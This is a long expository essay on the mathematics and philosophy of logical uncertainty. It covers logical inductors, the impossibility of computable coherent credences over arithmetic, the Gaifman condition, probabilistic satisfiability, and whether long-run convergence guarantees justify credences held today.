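The theorem requires the absolute values of the numbers c to have a total that stays below some fixed bound as n grows. Groups of two, seven or a thousand sentences are fine, but not groups that keep getting larger. Suppose group n contains n sentences, exactly one of them true. Dividing everything by n would satisfy the bound, but the theorem would then guarantee only that the distance between the credences' total and 1 becomes small compared with n. A total of √n would meet that guarantee, so the credences in a group of 10,000 sentences could add up to 100.

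### Ten claims about one digit of pi

Linear constraints alone do not explain why 1/10 is a sensible credence for "this remote digit of pi is a 7". Credences of 0.91 for a 7 and 0.01 for each other digit also add to 1. Good and Savage both wanted to explain this case, but Personal Probabilism could not justify preferring 1/10 to 9/10.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a theorem about frequencies. Roughly, a sequence of sentences is *pseudorandom* with frequency f if the long-run share of true sentences is f, both in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient method can select, even if the method uses the reasoner's own credences to choose. If an efficient program can list a pseudorandom sequence with frequency f, and the theory proves or disproves each sentence in it, then a logical inductor's credence in the nth sentence on day n tends to f.

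The paper's example uses the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast. The nth sentence is "The digit of pi in position Ack(n, n) is a 7." In the function's usual form, the position is 61 for n = 3, but for n = 4 it is too large to write out in digits. The sentence is still short because it only describes the position. If no efficient method can predict these digits, and one in ten of them is a 7, the credence in the nth sentence tends to 0.10.

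The trader that enforces this works like the one that bet on a series of programs similar to p, and it uses no information about any particular digit. If the price repeatedly falls to 0.07, the trader buys and gains an average of 0.03 per ticket. If the price is too high, it sells.

Exactly one of the ten sentences that give the digit as 0 through 9 is true, so their credences should total 1. If the digits are unpredictable and equally common, each credence is near 0.10 and the total is near 1. The total does not depend on the digits being unpredictable. If someone finds a quick way to tell whether each digit is odd or even, the credences in 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 can rise to 0.20 each when the digit is odd, while the others fall to 0, and the total is still 1.

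Some unpredictable series have no long-run frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues describe one made of clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true if a certain remote digit is even, and all false otherwise. Each cluster is about nine times as large as all the earlier ones together, so the share of true sentences is at least 90% at the end of a true cluster and at most about 10% at the end of a false one. A reasoner that gives every sentence 0.5 will look badly wrong most of the time, but it can do no better without a way to predict the digits. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case by considering only selections that include a limited number of sentences while earlier answers are still unknown. Half the sentences in such selections are true, so the credence on the diagonal tends to 0.5.

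### Learning early and not forgetting

The reasoner in the table of totals corrected every pair eventually, but always late. *Preemptive learning* rules out this pattern. Suppose that, for every n, the reasoner's credence in the nth sentence of an efficiently listed series is at least 0.6 on some day from day n onward. Then its credence in that sentence on day n can fall below 0.6 only by an amount that tends to 0 as n grows. The same holds for upper limits and for totals.

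The proof uses a trader that buys now and sells later. In the table, the trader does the reverse, selling both tickets of pair n on day n for a total of 2 and buying them back on day 2ⁿ for a total of 1. It then holds no tickets and has gained 1 in cash, whatever p outputs. A trader that kept doing this while keeping its open trades within a limit would exploit the reasoner, so no logical inductor can keep making corrections this large so late.

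This also gives another way to prove the result about totals. A logical inductor's limit credences in each group add up to 1. If the total on day n were often far from 1, a trader could bet that it would return to 1, without checking whether the deductive process had released anything about the group. Garrabrant and colleagues use this kind of argument in their full proof. The trader who waits for the deductive process comes from a simpler sketch of the proof.

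A reasoner could still get a total right on day n and wrong later. *Persistence of knowledge* limits this. If the limit credences in a series approach a pattern that an efficient program can compute, then for all large enough n, the credence in the nth sentence is close to that pattern on day n and every later day. For totals, the pattern is 1, 1, 1 and so on. So for any margin there is a number N such that, for every n above N, the nth group's total stays within that margin of 1 from day n onwards, even while the individual credences change.

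Persistence does not apply in the same way to the separate claims about digits of pi. Their limit credences are all 0 or 1, and if the digits are hard to predict, no efficient program can compute which. The credence in each claim may therefore stay near 0.10 for a long time and then jump to 0 or 1. Preemptive learning is still useful here, because it implies that if the credence in every claim n will be at 0.10 at some time after day n, the credence in claim n on day n must already tend to 0.10 as n grows.

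### The earlier standard of inductive coherence

*Inductive Coherence* set out a weaker standard shortly before logical induction. A reasoner is *inductively coherent* if its credences meet three conditions:

- The credence in a fixed contradiction tends to 0.
- If an efficient program lists sentences each of which provably implies the next, the credence in the nth sentence on day n converges.
- If efficient programs list groups of three sentences, and in every group the theory proves exactly one sentence true, the total credence in group n on day n tends to 1.

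Groups of three turn out to be enough for groups of any fixed size. For a pair, we can add a contradiction as the third sentence. For four sentences W, X, Y and Z of which exactly one is true, let V be "Y or Z". On late days, the following are all approximately true:

Pr(W) + Pr(X) + Pr(V) = 1,

Pr(Y) + Pr(Z) + Pr(not-V) = 1,

Pr(V) + Pr(not-V) = 1.

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives Pr(W) + Pr(X) + Pr(Y) + Pr(Z) = 1. The same step extends the result to five sentences, then six, and so on.

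The conditions also imply provability induction, because a theorem and two contradictions form a group of three, and limit coherence, because a program that lists the same sentence every day is efficient. To show that a computable reasoner can meet all three conditions, *Inductive Coherence* uses a version of Demski's prior that draws random programs and reads their outputs as lists of sentences.

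So getting the totals right doesn't require traders. But "Inductive Coherence" says there is no reason to expect an inductively coherent reasoner to give a 10% chance that a hard-to-compute digit of pi is a 7. It mentions computable methods that could learn such frequencies, but leaves open how to reconcile them with inductive coherence. Every logical inductor, however, is inductively coherent and also learns the frequencies of pseudorandom sequences.

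### Groups that are hard to find

All these guarantees require an efficient program that lists the groups. Suppose that for every n there is a number m such that exactly one of "p(n)=0" and "s(m)=0" is true, where s is another program, but finding m takes 2ⁿ steps. No efficient trader can find the partner of every "p(n)=0" by day n. A logical inductor might therefore keep giving the nth pair credences of 0.8 and 0.6 on day n, however large n gets, although it would eventually correct each pair.

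Describing the number can sometimes avoid this problem. If f is the function that takes n to m, a program can write "s(f(n))=0" without calculating f(n), just as it can write "p(n)=0" without running p. The theorem then applies to "p(n)=0" and "s(f(n))=0". But "s(m)=0" with the digits of m written out is a different sentence, and the reasoner may not yet have connected it to "s(f(n))=0".

The guarantees also don't cover every group at once. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues gives a price of 0 to every sentence that is not on the day's finite list. On day 1,000, the credences in "p(m)=0" and "p(m)=1" therefore total 0 for infinitely many inputs m. This is consistent with the theorem, which says that the totals tend to 1.

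Some trader checks pair n on day n, for every n. Once that trader has joined the combination, say on day 500, its formula puts both sentences of each day's pair on the daily list. If the pairs' total prices kept coming out too low, the trader could keep buying underpriced pairs forever, so shortfalls larger than any fixed margin must eventually stop.

The daily list therefore grows to include pair n by day n for all large enough n. It can do the same for every other series of groups that an efficient program can list, but each series has its own starting day. On any day, some series have not started yet, and infinitely many groups still have totals of 0. Even a series that starts early may start too late for A and B, which are the seventh pair. If the totals become reliable only from pair 1,000 onwards, the theorem allows credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B on day 7.

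## Whether any computable reasoner could be coherent from the start

A logical inductor may still be incoherent about A and B on day 7. Mercier and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have coherent credences from day 1 if it must have a credence in every sentence of arithmetic and respect everything that Peano arithmetic proves. Garrabrant and colleagues had already stated this in *Inductive Coherence*, where they describe coherent credences as what a reasoner might reach if it could think forever.

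Mercier and colleagues take their question from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He thought of a system for assigning probabilities to hypotheses as a design for a learning machine, so he wanted its probabilities to be accessible. He also wanted its language to be rich enough for empirical science. Mercier and colleagues take these requirements to mean that the language should include arithmetic and that the probabilities should, ideally, be computable.

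### From coherent credences to a complete theory

A credence such as 1/√2 has infinitely many digits, so no program can print it in full. Credences therefore count as computable if a program can take any sentence and any n and produce a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the credence in that sentence. The program may take as long as it needs.

Suppose there were such a program for coherent credences. The proof uses it to build a theory, one sentence at a time. List all the sentences of arithmetic in some order. The credences in the first sentence and its negation add up to 1, so at least one of them is above 0. Approximate both more and more closely until one is certain to be above 0, and keep that sentence. Now take the next sentence on the list. The kept sentence can be true together with it or together with its negation, and the credences in these two combinations add up to the credence in the kept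 sentence. At least one combination therefore has a credence above 0, and the procedure can continue in the same way. It might begin like this:

| Next sentence | Credence in everything kept so far, with this sentence | The same, with its negation | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(7)=0 | 1 | 0 | p(7)=0 |
| Goodstein's theorem | 0.7 | 0.3 | Goodstein's theorem |
| Another independent sentence | 0.2 | 0.5 | its negation |

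If both combinations have credences above 0, the program can keep whichever it confirms sooner. (Mercier and colleagues instead take the first in a fixed order whose credence is above 0. That version needs this small repair, because no approximation can confirm that a credence is exactly 0.)

For every sentence, the procedure keeps either the sentence or its negation. The kept sentences are also consistent with Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic proved that some of them could not all be true, their conjunction would have a credence of 0, but the procedure ensures that this credence is always above 0. The kept sentences therefore form a completion of Peano arithmetic that a program can list. That list could serve as the axioms of a consistent, complete formal system that includes arithmetic, which Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out. So no program computes coherent credences.

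The theorem also covers programs that only approach each credence from below, for example by outputting a lower bound of 0.6 and later 0.65. Coherent credences in X and not-X sum to 1, so subtracting a lower bound for not-X from 1 gives an upper bound for X. Such a program could therefore compute every credence.

A program can give every theorem a credence of 1 without being able to decide which sentences are theorems, for example by giving every sentence a credence of 1. Even coherent credences can be 1 for some independent sentences, so a credence of 1 does not identify a theorem. The fact that no program can decide which sentences are theorems is therefore not enough to show that no program can have coherent credences. The longer proof is needed because it also uses the rule about sums.

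### A program that does the opposite

The difficulty is not confined to independent sentences. It also affects sentences about programs like p, which anyone could settle by running the program.

Suppose a program computes a reasoner's credences. Let d be another program that computes this reasoner's credence in "d outputs 1" to within 0.01. (Standard techniques allow a program to refer to its own code.) Then d outputs 0 if the estimate is at least 0.5, and 1 otherwise.

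Since d always halts, Peano arithmetic proves what it outputs. If it outputs 1, the coherent credence in "d outputs 1" is 1, but the reasoner's credence is below 0.51. If it outputs 0, the coherent credence is 0, but the reasoner's credence is at least 0.49. Either way, the credence is wrong by at least 0.49. A version of d with a finer estimate raises this lower bound as close to 0.5 as we like, so computable credences cannot be even nearly right about every sentence.

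Another reasoner might be right about d, but this one cannot run d before settling its credence, because running d involves computing that credence. Changing the reasoner's program doesn't help, because the new program has its own d.

For a logical inductor, there is a new program of this kind each day. Let dₙ output 1 if the inductor's credence in "dₙ outputs 1" on day n is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. That credence is always wrong by at least 0.5, but it tends to 0.5 as n grows, because a trader could profit if it persistently differed from 0.5. The credence in "dₙ outputs 0" also tends to 0.5, so the two credences sum to nearly 1, as coherence requires, even though each is still off by about 0.5.

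### Coherent credences in the limit

Mercier and colleagues also prove that some coherent credences are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a sequence of estimates for each sentence that converges to its coherent credence.

Their construction uses an observation by the logician Solomon Feferman. A procedure goes through the sentences of arithmetic in order and keeps each one unless Peano arithmetic and the sentences already kept disprove it, in which case it keeps the negation. No program can always determine whether a disproof exists, but a program can keep each sentence until it finds a disproof. If it finds a disproof of the fifth sentence, it switches to the negation and reconsiders every later sentence. Its choices for the first n sentences can change at most 2ⁿ − 1 times, so those for the first ten are final after at most 1,023 changes. But the program may never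 be able to determine that it has made the last change, because a disproof could always turn up later.

The result is a completion of Peano arithmetic. Giving its sentences credence 1 and all others credence 0 is coherent, but it leaves no uncertainty, so conditioning on evidence can never change these credences. Mercier and colleagues therefore add symbols for observations to the language and take a weighted average of several completions. For example, a completion that starts from "the first toss lands heads" might have weight 0.6, and one that starts from "the first toss lands tails" weight 0.4. The average is still coherent and computable in the limit, and its credence of 0.6 in heads can change when someone looks at the coin.

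The limit credences of a logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues prove coherent, are also of this kind, because a program computes the daily credences that converge to them. They are less dogmatic than an average of finitely many completions, which gives credence 0 to every sentence that is false in all of those completions. Some of these sentences are always independent of Peano arithmetic, because it has infinitely many completions. A logical inductor's limit credence in an independent sentence is never 0.

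A computable reasoner with opinions about all of arithmetic can therefore become coherent in the limit, but it is incoherent on every day before that. Mercier and colleagues find such credences unsatisfactory because nobody can tell how close the current estimate is to its limit.

### A stronger condition on "there is"

So far, coherence has required certainty only about what Peano arithmetic proves. In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, Gaifman and Snir (1982) use possible worlds that all agree about arithmetic and differ only in empirical matters, such as whether the 13th toss of a coin lands heads. They therefore require every truth of arithmetic to have probability 1, whether or not anyone can prove it.

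They also include what is now called the Gaifman condition. Under this condition, the probability that some number has property F is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the numbers from 0 to n has it. For example, if a reasoner's credence that p outputs 1 on at least one input from 0 to n rises towards 0.75 as n increases, its credence that p outputs 1 on some input must be 0.75. Likewise, the credence that every number has F must be the limit of the credences that all the numbers from 0 to n have it.

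This condition is natural if the only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and Mercier and colleagues show that it follows from assuming that this is true in every possible world. But in some completions of Peano arithmetic, only an extra element beyond these numbers has F.

Mercier and colleagues prove that if credences are coherent with Peano arithmetic and also satisfy the Gaifman condition, they must be 1 for every truth of arithmetic and 0 for every falsehood. The argument works up from simple sentences to more complicated ones:

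- Take "some number has F", where a calculation can check whether any given number has F. If the sentence is true, a calculation proves it, so its credence is 1. If it is false, Peano arithmetic disproves every instance. The credence that one of the numbers from 0 to n has F is then always 0, and by the Gaifman condition so is the credence in the whole sentence.
- "Every number has F" is the negation of "some number lacks F", so its credence also matches the truth.
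- In "there is a number x such that every number y stands in a certain relation to it", each instance already has a credence of 1 or 0 that matches the truth. The Gaifman condition then gives the whole sentence the right credence. The same step deals with longer alternations of "there is" and "every".

As printed, condition (ii) of the theorem mistakenly defines the credence in "X or Y", when X and Y exclude each other, as the product of their credences instead of the sum. The proof uses Pr(not-X) = 1 − Pr(X), which follows from the sum rule. Under the product rule, the credences in X and not-X would have to multiply to 1, so both would be 1.

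Goodstein's theorem shows how much the Gaifman condition adds. For each particular starting number, Peano arithmetic can prove by calculation that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0. The Gaifman condition therefore requires a credence of 1 in the theorem, which says this of every starting number, while a logical inductor that works from Peano arithmetic converges to a lower one.

Such credences are not even computable in the limit. A formula of arithmetic can describe any credences that are computable in the limit, but Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. Gaifman and Snir avoid the problem by calling a probability definable if a formula describes its values on simple empirical sentences, since those values determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that this definition leaves out the arithmetic, which was the reason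 for choosing a rich language.

Abram Demski gave a similar argument in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a mailing-list discussion begun in 2013. He concluded that the Gaifman condition seemed useless for representing uncertainty about mathematics. Marcus Hutter, whose work had prompted the discussion, replied that his probabilities were a model of learning from examples and a "theoretical gold standard to approximate and aim at".

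### Certainty about generalizations

A weaker condition applies only to sentences of the form "every number has F", where a calculation can check each instance. It requires that as a reasoner sees more instances of a true sentence, its credence in the sentence tends to 1. Will Sawin and Demski proved in July 2013 that if computable credences meet this condition and some plausible requirements of coherence, the limits of those credences must be arbitrarily low for some short true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that …". The result appeared in *New report* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

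This can happen with a sentence about the reasoner's own credences. Let S be the sentence "for every margin and every day, there is a later day on which the credence in S is within that margin of 0". Assume that the reasoner's credences converge to coherent limits, and that the limit is 1 for every true generalization with checkable instances. Then S is true exactly when the credence in S converges to 0.

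Suppose S is false. Then from some day on, the credence in S stays above some margin. This claim is a true generalization about all later days, and a calculation can check each day, so the limit credence in the claim is 1. But the claim implies not-S, so the limit credence in S is 0, which contradicts the supposition. S is therefore true, and its limit credence is 0.

A reasoner that becomes certain of every true generalization of this simple kind thus also becomes certain that some true sentence is false. A logical inductor never becomes certain that a true sentence is false, so it cannot become certain of every such generalization. For example, it does not become certain that the program r always outputs 0, 1 or 2.

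*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter et al., 2012) discusses a related conflict. The Gaifman condition is inconsistent with giving positive probability to every sentence that is true in some model, though it is consistent with a weaker version of that principle. Gaifman and Snir describe the same tension as a trade-off in which definable probabilities can always be made less dogmatic, but only by making them more complex.

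### Coherence over a finite list

Nobody has an opinion about every sentence of arithmetic. Suppose a reasoner has credences in only a few hundred sentences, built from simple units with "and", "or" and "not". The problem of deciding whether these credences are coherent is called probabilistic satisfiability. According to *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019), George Boole first proposed it, and several people rediscovered it before Nils Nilsson brought it to the attention of computer scientists in 1986. By de Finetti's theorem, the credences are coherent exactly when they avoid every Dutch book.

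Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, repeat an example of Nilsson's. If X has a credence of 0.8 and Y has 0.3, "if X then Y" cannot have 0.6, because X must be true and Y false in worlds with a total weight of at least 0.5, which leaves at most 0.5 for "if X then Y". In general, credences are coherent if some assignment of weights to the possible combinations of true and false gives exactly those credences. With 100 units such as X and Y, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, and a computer that examined a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to examine them all.

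Checking a proposed answer is much easier. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if any set of weights fits m credences, some set fits them using at most m + 1 combinations. For 200 credences, a list of 201 weighted combinations is enough to prove coherence.

They also show that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a quick method of finding one would also solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Their proof starts from a problem already known to be NP-complete, which is whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. They turn the network into a set of credences:

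- For each point, a credence of 1/3 that it is red, 1/3 that it is blue and 1/3 that it is green.
- For each point, a credence of 1 that it does not have two colours at once.
- For each connection, a credence of 1 that its two ends are not both red, not both blue and not both green.

If these credences are coherent, every combination with a positive weight gives each point exactly one colour and is therefore a correct colouring. Conversely, if there is a correct colouring, rotating its colours gives two more, and giving each of the three a weight of 1/3 produces exactly these credences. A quick test for coherence would therefore also quickly determine whether a correct colouring exists.

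None of these sentences involves more than two units. If the reasoner were certain of every sentence on a list like this, it could quickly check whether they could all be true together. Partial confidence makes the problem harder, although Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a quick method for cases where the connections between units never form a loop.

Coherence over such a list is still easy to achieve. A reasoner could treat every unit as false and give each sentence a credence of 1 or 0 accordingly, which is quick and perfectly coherent but ignores all the evidence. But it is hard to tell whether the opinions one already has reasons for can be held together coherently.

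### What each view can take from these limits

Some philosophers hold that people ought to do only what they can do. On that principle, computable reasoners with opinions about all of arithmetic are not required to be coherent at every moment. Lopez-Wild makes a similar argument in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. Some Bayesians require credences to add up only across finite lists of exclusive possibilities, while others extend the rule to infinite lists. Lopez-Wild proves that, over a broad class of possibilities, credences that obey only the finite rule are never computable, and concludes that bounded agents should follow the infinite rule.

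People who regard coherence as an ideal, in the thin sense of "ought" that Smithies describes, can accept all these theorems without giving up that ideal. Hutter's term "gold standard" reflects much the same attitude.

The argument from "can" also excuses less than it seems to. Nobody can write a very long book without mistakes, but a writer could have avoided any particular mistake. The theorem of Mercier and colleagues likewise concerns all the sentences of arithmetic together. For any finite number of them, including A and B, some program has the right answers built in. A reasoner with credences of 0.8 and 0.6 may be able to argue that running p takes too much computation, but not that coherence about p(7) is impossible.

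Hacking's view requires certainty only of what the reasoner has worked out, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Following it may still take a lot of computation. Once a reasoner has ruled out every world that breaks the rules for "and", "or" and "not", checking its credences against the remaining worlds is a case of probabilistic satisfiability. Garber's version requires credences to pass this check from the start.

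On the graded view, every computable reasoner with opinions about all of arithmetic is at fault to some degree, and the program d shows that the reasoner's worst error is always at least about 0.5. The fault is also hard to measure, because a fast method for calculating a finite list's distance from coherence would show whether that distance was 0, and so would solve probabilistic satisfiability quickly.

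Garrabrant and colleagues start from the impossibility and propose a criterion that a computable reasoner can meet while assigning credences to every sentence in the language.

### Poorer languages and weaker logics

A reasoner could instead stay fully coherent by assigning credences to fewer statements. Gaifman and Snir describe the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory of probability, which used a language with names for individuals and a few simple properties but no way to say "every" or "there is". Computable coherent credences are easy to find for this language. For example, a reasoner could treat "the first ball is red", "the second ball is red" and so on as independent tosses of a fair coin. But it could not state the hypothesis that all the balls are red, or a law of physics.

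A less severe restriction keeps arithmetic but allows "every" and "there is" only up to a stated limit, as in "every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes". A program can settle any such sentence by checking finitely many cases, so computable credences can be coherent. Mercier and colleagues call this restriction "draconian". Peano arithmetic proves or disproves every sentence of this kind, so the only coherent credences are 1 and 0, which removes the uncertainty that the theory was supposed to describe. For example, before a coherent reasoner could assign any credence to "p outputs 0 on input 7 within a million steps", it would have to do the equivalent of running p for a million steps.

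Another option is to keep the whole language but weaken the logic. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes initial credences that follow only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A random procedure draws sentences, as in Demski's earlier method, but checks only this limited kind of consistency. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that these credences can be computed to any accuracy because there is a known time by which the procedure has almost certainly drawn either a given sentence or its negation.

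The reasoner then conditions on theorems as it learns them. Until a sentence is settled, the reasoner's credence in it cannot get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, whatever order the proofs arrive in. The credences also converge, even if some sentences are never settled, so a mathematician could not keep them oscillating forever by choosing which proofs to publish.

These credences are coherent under the weaker logic but not under full logic, since many theorems of Peano arithmetic start with a credence below 1. At the start, the reasoner treats "p(7)=0" as a unit with no connection to the axioms. The weaker logic is still too strong because it requires certainty about even the longest truths that depend only on "and", "or" and "not", a requirement Eells criticized in Garber's version. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* therefore proposes a looser scheme in which the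 reasoner learns the rules of logic from the theorems it sees. According to an update to the proposal, some of these rules can end up forbidding both a sentence and its negation, and this problem is unsolved.

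## Whether long-run guarantees justify incoherent credences today

A reasoner who has to bet on p(7) today must use today's credences. Most theorems about logical inductors describe what happens on all sufficiently late days, without indicating whether today is one of them. So someone who thinks rational credences are coherent at every moment can accept all these theorems and still deny that they excuse credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. Two further results of Garrabrant and colleagues strengthen this objection.

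### A ruined day

If we change all of a logical inductor's credences on day 23 to 0 and leave every other day as it was, then on that day it gives credence 0 to 1+1=2, and to both A and not-A for any sentence A. The altered sequence is still a logical inductor, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two sequences of credences differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is.

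Suppose an efficient trader exploited the altered sequence. We could replace every day 23 price in its formulas with 0 and have it place no orders that day. Against the original sequence, the rewritten trader would make the same trades at the same prices on every other day, so its net worth could differ from the first trader's only by the limited amount the first trader gained or lost on day 23. The rewritten trader would therefore exploit the original sequence, which no efficient trader can do.

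The same argument works for a billion days of bad credences, so nobody can tell from a record of past credences whether a reasoner is a logical inductor. Whatever the record contains, the reasoner would be a logical inductor if it followed the algorithm from tomorrow on, but not if it priced "1+1=2" at 0.5 forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues relate the result to Cromwell's rule, which forbids credences of 0 and 1 except in logical truths and falsehoods. People who learn only by conditioning need this rule because conditioning rescales credences, so a mistaken 0 stays at 0. A logical inductor can break the rule and recover. For example, it might become certain one day that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, and later correct the mistake. This is an advantage over conditioning, but it doesn't help anyone who has to bet before the correction.

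### No timetable for believing theorems

The long-run guarantees would be more useful if we knew when credences would get close to their limits. Suppose a function takes a sentence and a margin and returns a day after which, if the sentence is a theorem, its credence stays within that margin of 1. For a particular sentence and a margin of 0.01, the function might return day 5,000, which would mean that if the sentence is a theorem, its credence is at least 0.99 on every later day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any logical inductor whose theory is strong enough to describe computations, no program can compute such a function.

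The proof shows that a program for f could be used to decide which sentences are theorems. Given a sentence X, run two searches at once:

- Look for a proof of X.
- Look for a whole number b and a day n later than f(X, 1/b) on which the credence in X is at most 1 − 1/b.

If X is a theorem, the first search eventually succeeds, and the second never does because f is correct. If X is not a theorem, the first search never succeeds, but the second does, because a logical inductor's limit credence in X is below 1, so for some b the credence stays below 1 − 1/b from some day on. Exactly one search therefore succeeds, and which one it is shows whether X is a theorem. No program can decide this for every sentence, so no program can compute f.

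A correct day exists for A, so a program could print it. The proof shows only that no single program can find a correct day for every theorem.

Other computable methods that become coherent in the limit also lack a computable timetable for their convergence. Suppose that a program's daily credences converged to coherent limits and that we could compute such a timetable. We could then find any limit credence to within, say, 0.01 by looking up the right day and computing that day's credence. The limits would therefore be computable coherent credences over all of arithmetic, which Mercier and colleagues proved impossible. So the missing timetable is no reason to prefer another computable method with coherent limits, but it is a reason to doubt that coherence in the limit can justify anyone's credences at a finite time.

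### Convergence and the next guess

Philosophers have made a similar objection to theories of induction. Hans Reichenbach defended the *straight rule*, which estimates the long-run frequency of an outcome by its frequency so far. After three heads in four tosses, the estimate is 0.75. If the frequency of heads has a limit, these estimates converge to it. But a rule that gives 0.01 after those four tosses and otherwise agrees with the straight rule converges to the same limit. Nielsen and Wofsey write in *Speed-Optimal Induction and Dynamic Coherence* that convergence places no constraints on short-term conjectures.

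They answer the objection by also requiring speed, an idea they take from the philosopher Cory Juhl. One method beats another on a given sequence and margin if it comes within that margin of the true frequency, and stays there, before the other does. A convergent method is *speed-optimal* if, whenever another convergent method beats it on one sequence and margin, it beats that method on some other sequence or margin.

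Nielsen and Wofsey prove that a finite set of conjectures can be part of a speed-optimal method exactly when it is *dynamically coherent*, which roughly means that each conjecture lies within the range of the conjectures that could come next. One of their examples estimates the frequency of heads by the straight rule, except that it estimates 0.5 after two tails. After a single tail it estimates 0, although its next estimate will be 0.5 whichever way the coin lands. Changing the 0 to 0.5 never makes the rule slower, and makes it faster if the coin then alternates between heads and tails forever.

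A long-run aim can therefore constrain what someone should think now, but only weakly. Nielsen and Wofsey show that a rule starting with a stock of imaginary tosses is also speed-optimal. If the stock contains 900 heads and 100 tails, the rule's estimate of the chance of heads after ten real tails in a row is still 900/1,010, or about 0.89.

The requirement doesn't carry over directly to logical inductors either. Suppose a logical inductor's credence in A settles above 0.9 only on day 50. We can change its credence in A to 1 on the first 50 days and leave everything else alone. Since only finitely many days differ, the result is another logical inductor, which is faster about A and no slower about anything else. Every computable reasoner is wrong about some provable or disprovable sentence on day 1, so the same change can improve any logical inductor, and none is speed-optimal. An estimate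 for coin tosses that is better for one sequence is worse for another, but p(7) has only one logically possible value, so improving an estimate of it has no such drawback. A useful standard of speed for logic would have to compare methods over many problems and give no credit for built-in answers.

### Rates in statistics and in logic

Defenders of logical induction can reply that its main attraction is timely learning. If p takes 2ⁿ steps on input n, a reasoner that waits for the output needs about a trillion days to correct its credences in the 40th pair. A logical inductor's credences in that pair should add up to nearly 1 by day 40, if 40 is large enough. Defenders can therefore argue that we should judge credences by the method that produced them, and that a method that finds patterns so long before proofs are available is a good one.

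However, the theorems give no bound on how many days convergence takes, and they would still hold if someone had set the credences to 0 for the first million days.

Mercier and colleagues think that a limit without a rate of convergence is useless to finite beings, who cannot even tell whether the current estimate is too high or too low. They say that a probability we can compute only in the limit is as useless for our purposes as one that no formula of arithmetic can define.

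Mercier and colleagues do not reject every appeal to the long run. They think a common objection to long-run guarantees, the economist John Maynard Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, is too quick. Statisticians constantly use results about ever larger samples to reason from finite ones, and they can do so because they often know the rate of convergence. If a pollster questions n people chosen at random, the chance that the sample's share of supporters is off by more than 5 percentage points is at most 100/n. The pollster can calculate this bound before calling anyone, and for 10,000 people it is 1%.

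A pollster's margin of error depends on the assumption that the sample is random, which the answers themselves cannot establish. The convergence theorems for logical inductors give no comparable margin for today's credences, even when all their assumptions hold. It therefore doesn't help a defender of logical induction to reply that every guarantee depends on some assumption.

Bayesians who learn by conditioning sometimes do have a rate of convergence. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, study reasoners whose credences are coherent and computable. A standard theorem guarantees that such a reasoner's estimates converge to the truth with probability 1, but doesn't specify the sequences of observations on which they converge. Huttegger and colleagues show that for suitable classes of quantities,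 these are the algorithmically random sequences, which pass certain computable tests for being typical by the reasoner's own credences. They also determine when a program can compute the rate.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, use these results to answer those who doubt that convergence theorems matter philosophically. They argue that computable probability is a more realistic model of people with limited powers. Their approach helps with coin tosses and measurements, where computable coherent credences exist, but it cannot give a convergence rate for a reasoner with credences in every sentence of arithmetic, because no computable credences over that language are coherent.

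### Counting the bad days

The particular algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does come with a numerical guarantee, which follows from the lemmas they use to prove that it works. Suppose the deductive process has released "exactly one of A and B is true". Let S be the sum of the day's credences in A and B, and consider a trader that buys

1 − S

tickets on each sentence every day. If S is above 1, this number is negative and the trader sells instead. A pair of tickets costs S and pays exactly 1, so the trader's gain each day is

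(1 − S) × (1 − S) = (1 − S)².

In every plausible world, the trader gains the square of the difference between the sum of the credences and 1. With credences of 0.8 and 0.6, it sells 0.4 of a ticket on each sentence and gains 0.16.

Let k be this trader's place on TradingFirm's list. Because it never loses, even the copy with the smallest budget, 1, makes all its trades. The limit of 3 × 2^(k+b) on a copy's gains therefore keeps the trader's total gain below 6 × 2^k. That gain is also the total of the squared gaps, counted from the later of day k and the day the deductive process released the fact about A and B. Large gaps can therefore occur on only so many days:

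| Gap between the sum and 1 | Trader's gain per day | Limit on such days if k = 1 | Limit on such days if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | at least 0.16 | 75 | 39 million |
| 0.1 or more | at least 0.01 | 1,200 | 629 million |
| 0.01 or more | at least 0.0001 | 120,000 | 63 billion |

In general, gaps of 0.1 or more occur on fewer than 600 × 2^k days. (Counting the copies with larger budgets, which make the same trades, would halve these limits.)

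The calculation also works for a series of pairs. Suppose the last line of the code makes it easy to prove that p outputs 0 or 1, so that by day n the deductive process has released this fact about each of the first n inputs. A single trader can then trade in the first n pairs on day n, and the same limit covers all its pairs together. The first million days contain about 500 billion combinations of a day and a pair. If k is 20, then after the trader starts, the sum differs from 1 by 0.1 or more in fewer than 629 million of them, or about 0.13%. This is a finite version of timely learning, but it applies only to groups whose sentences the deductive process has already shown to be exclusive and exhaustive.

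The limit on the number of bad days does not show when the last one will come. An observer can compute past credences and count the bad days so far. With k = 20, if there have been 600 million, fewer than 30 million are left, but if there have been none, all 629 million may still be to come. A good record therefore doesn't reduce the number of bad days still allowed, so it doesn't help guarantee that today isn't one.

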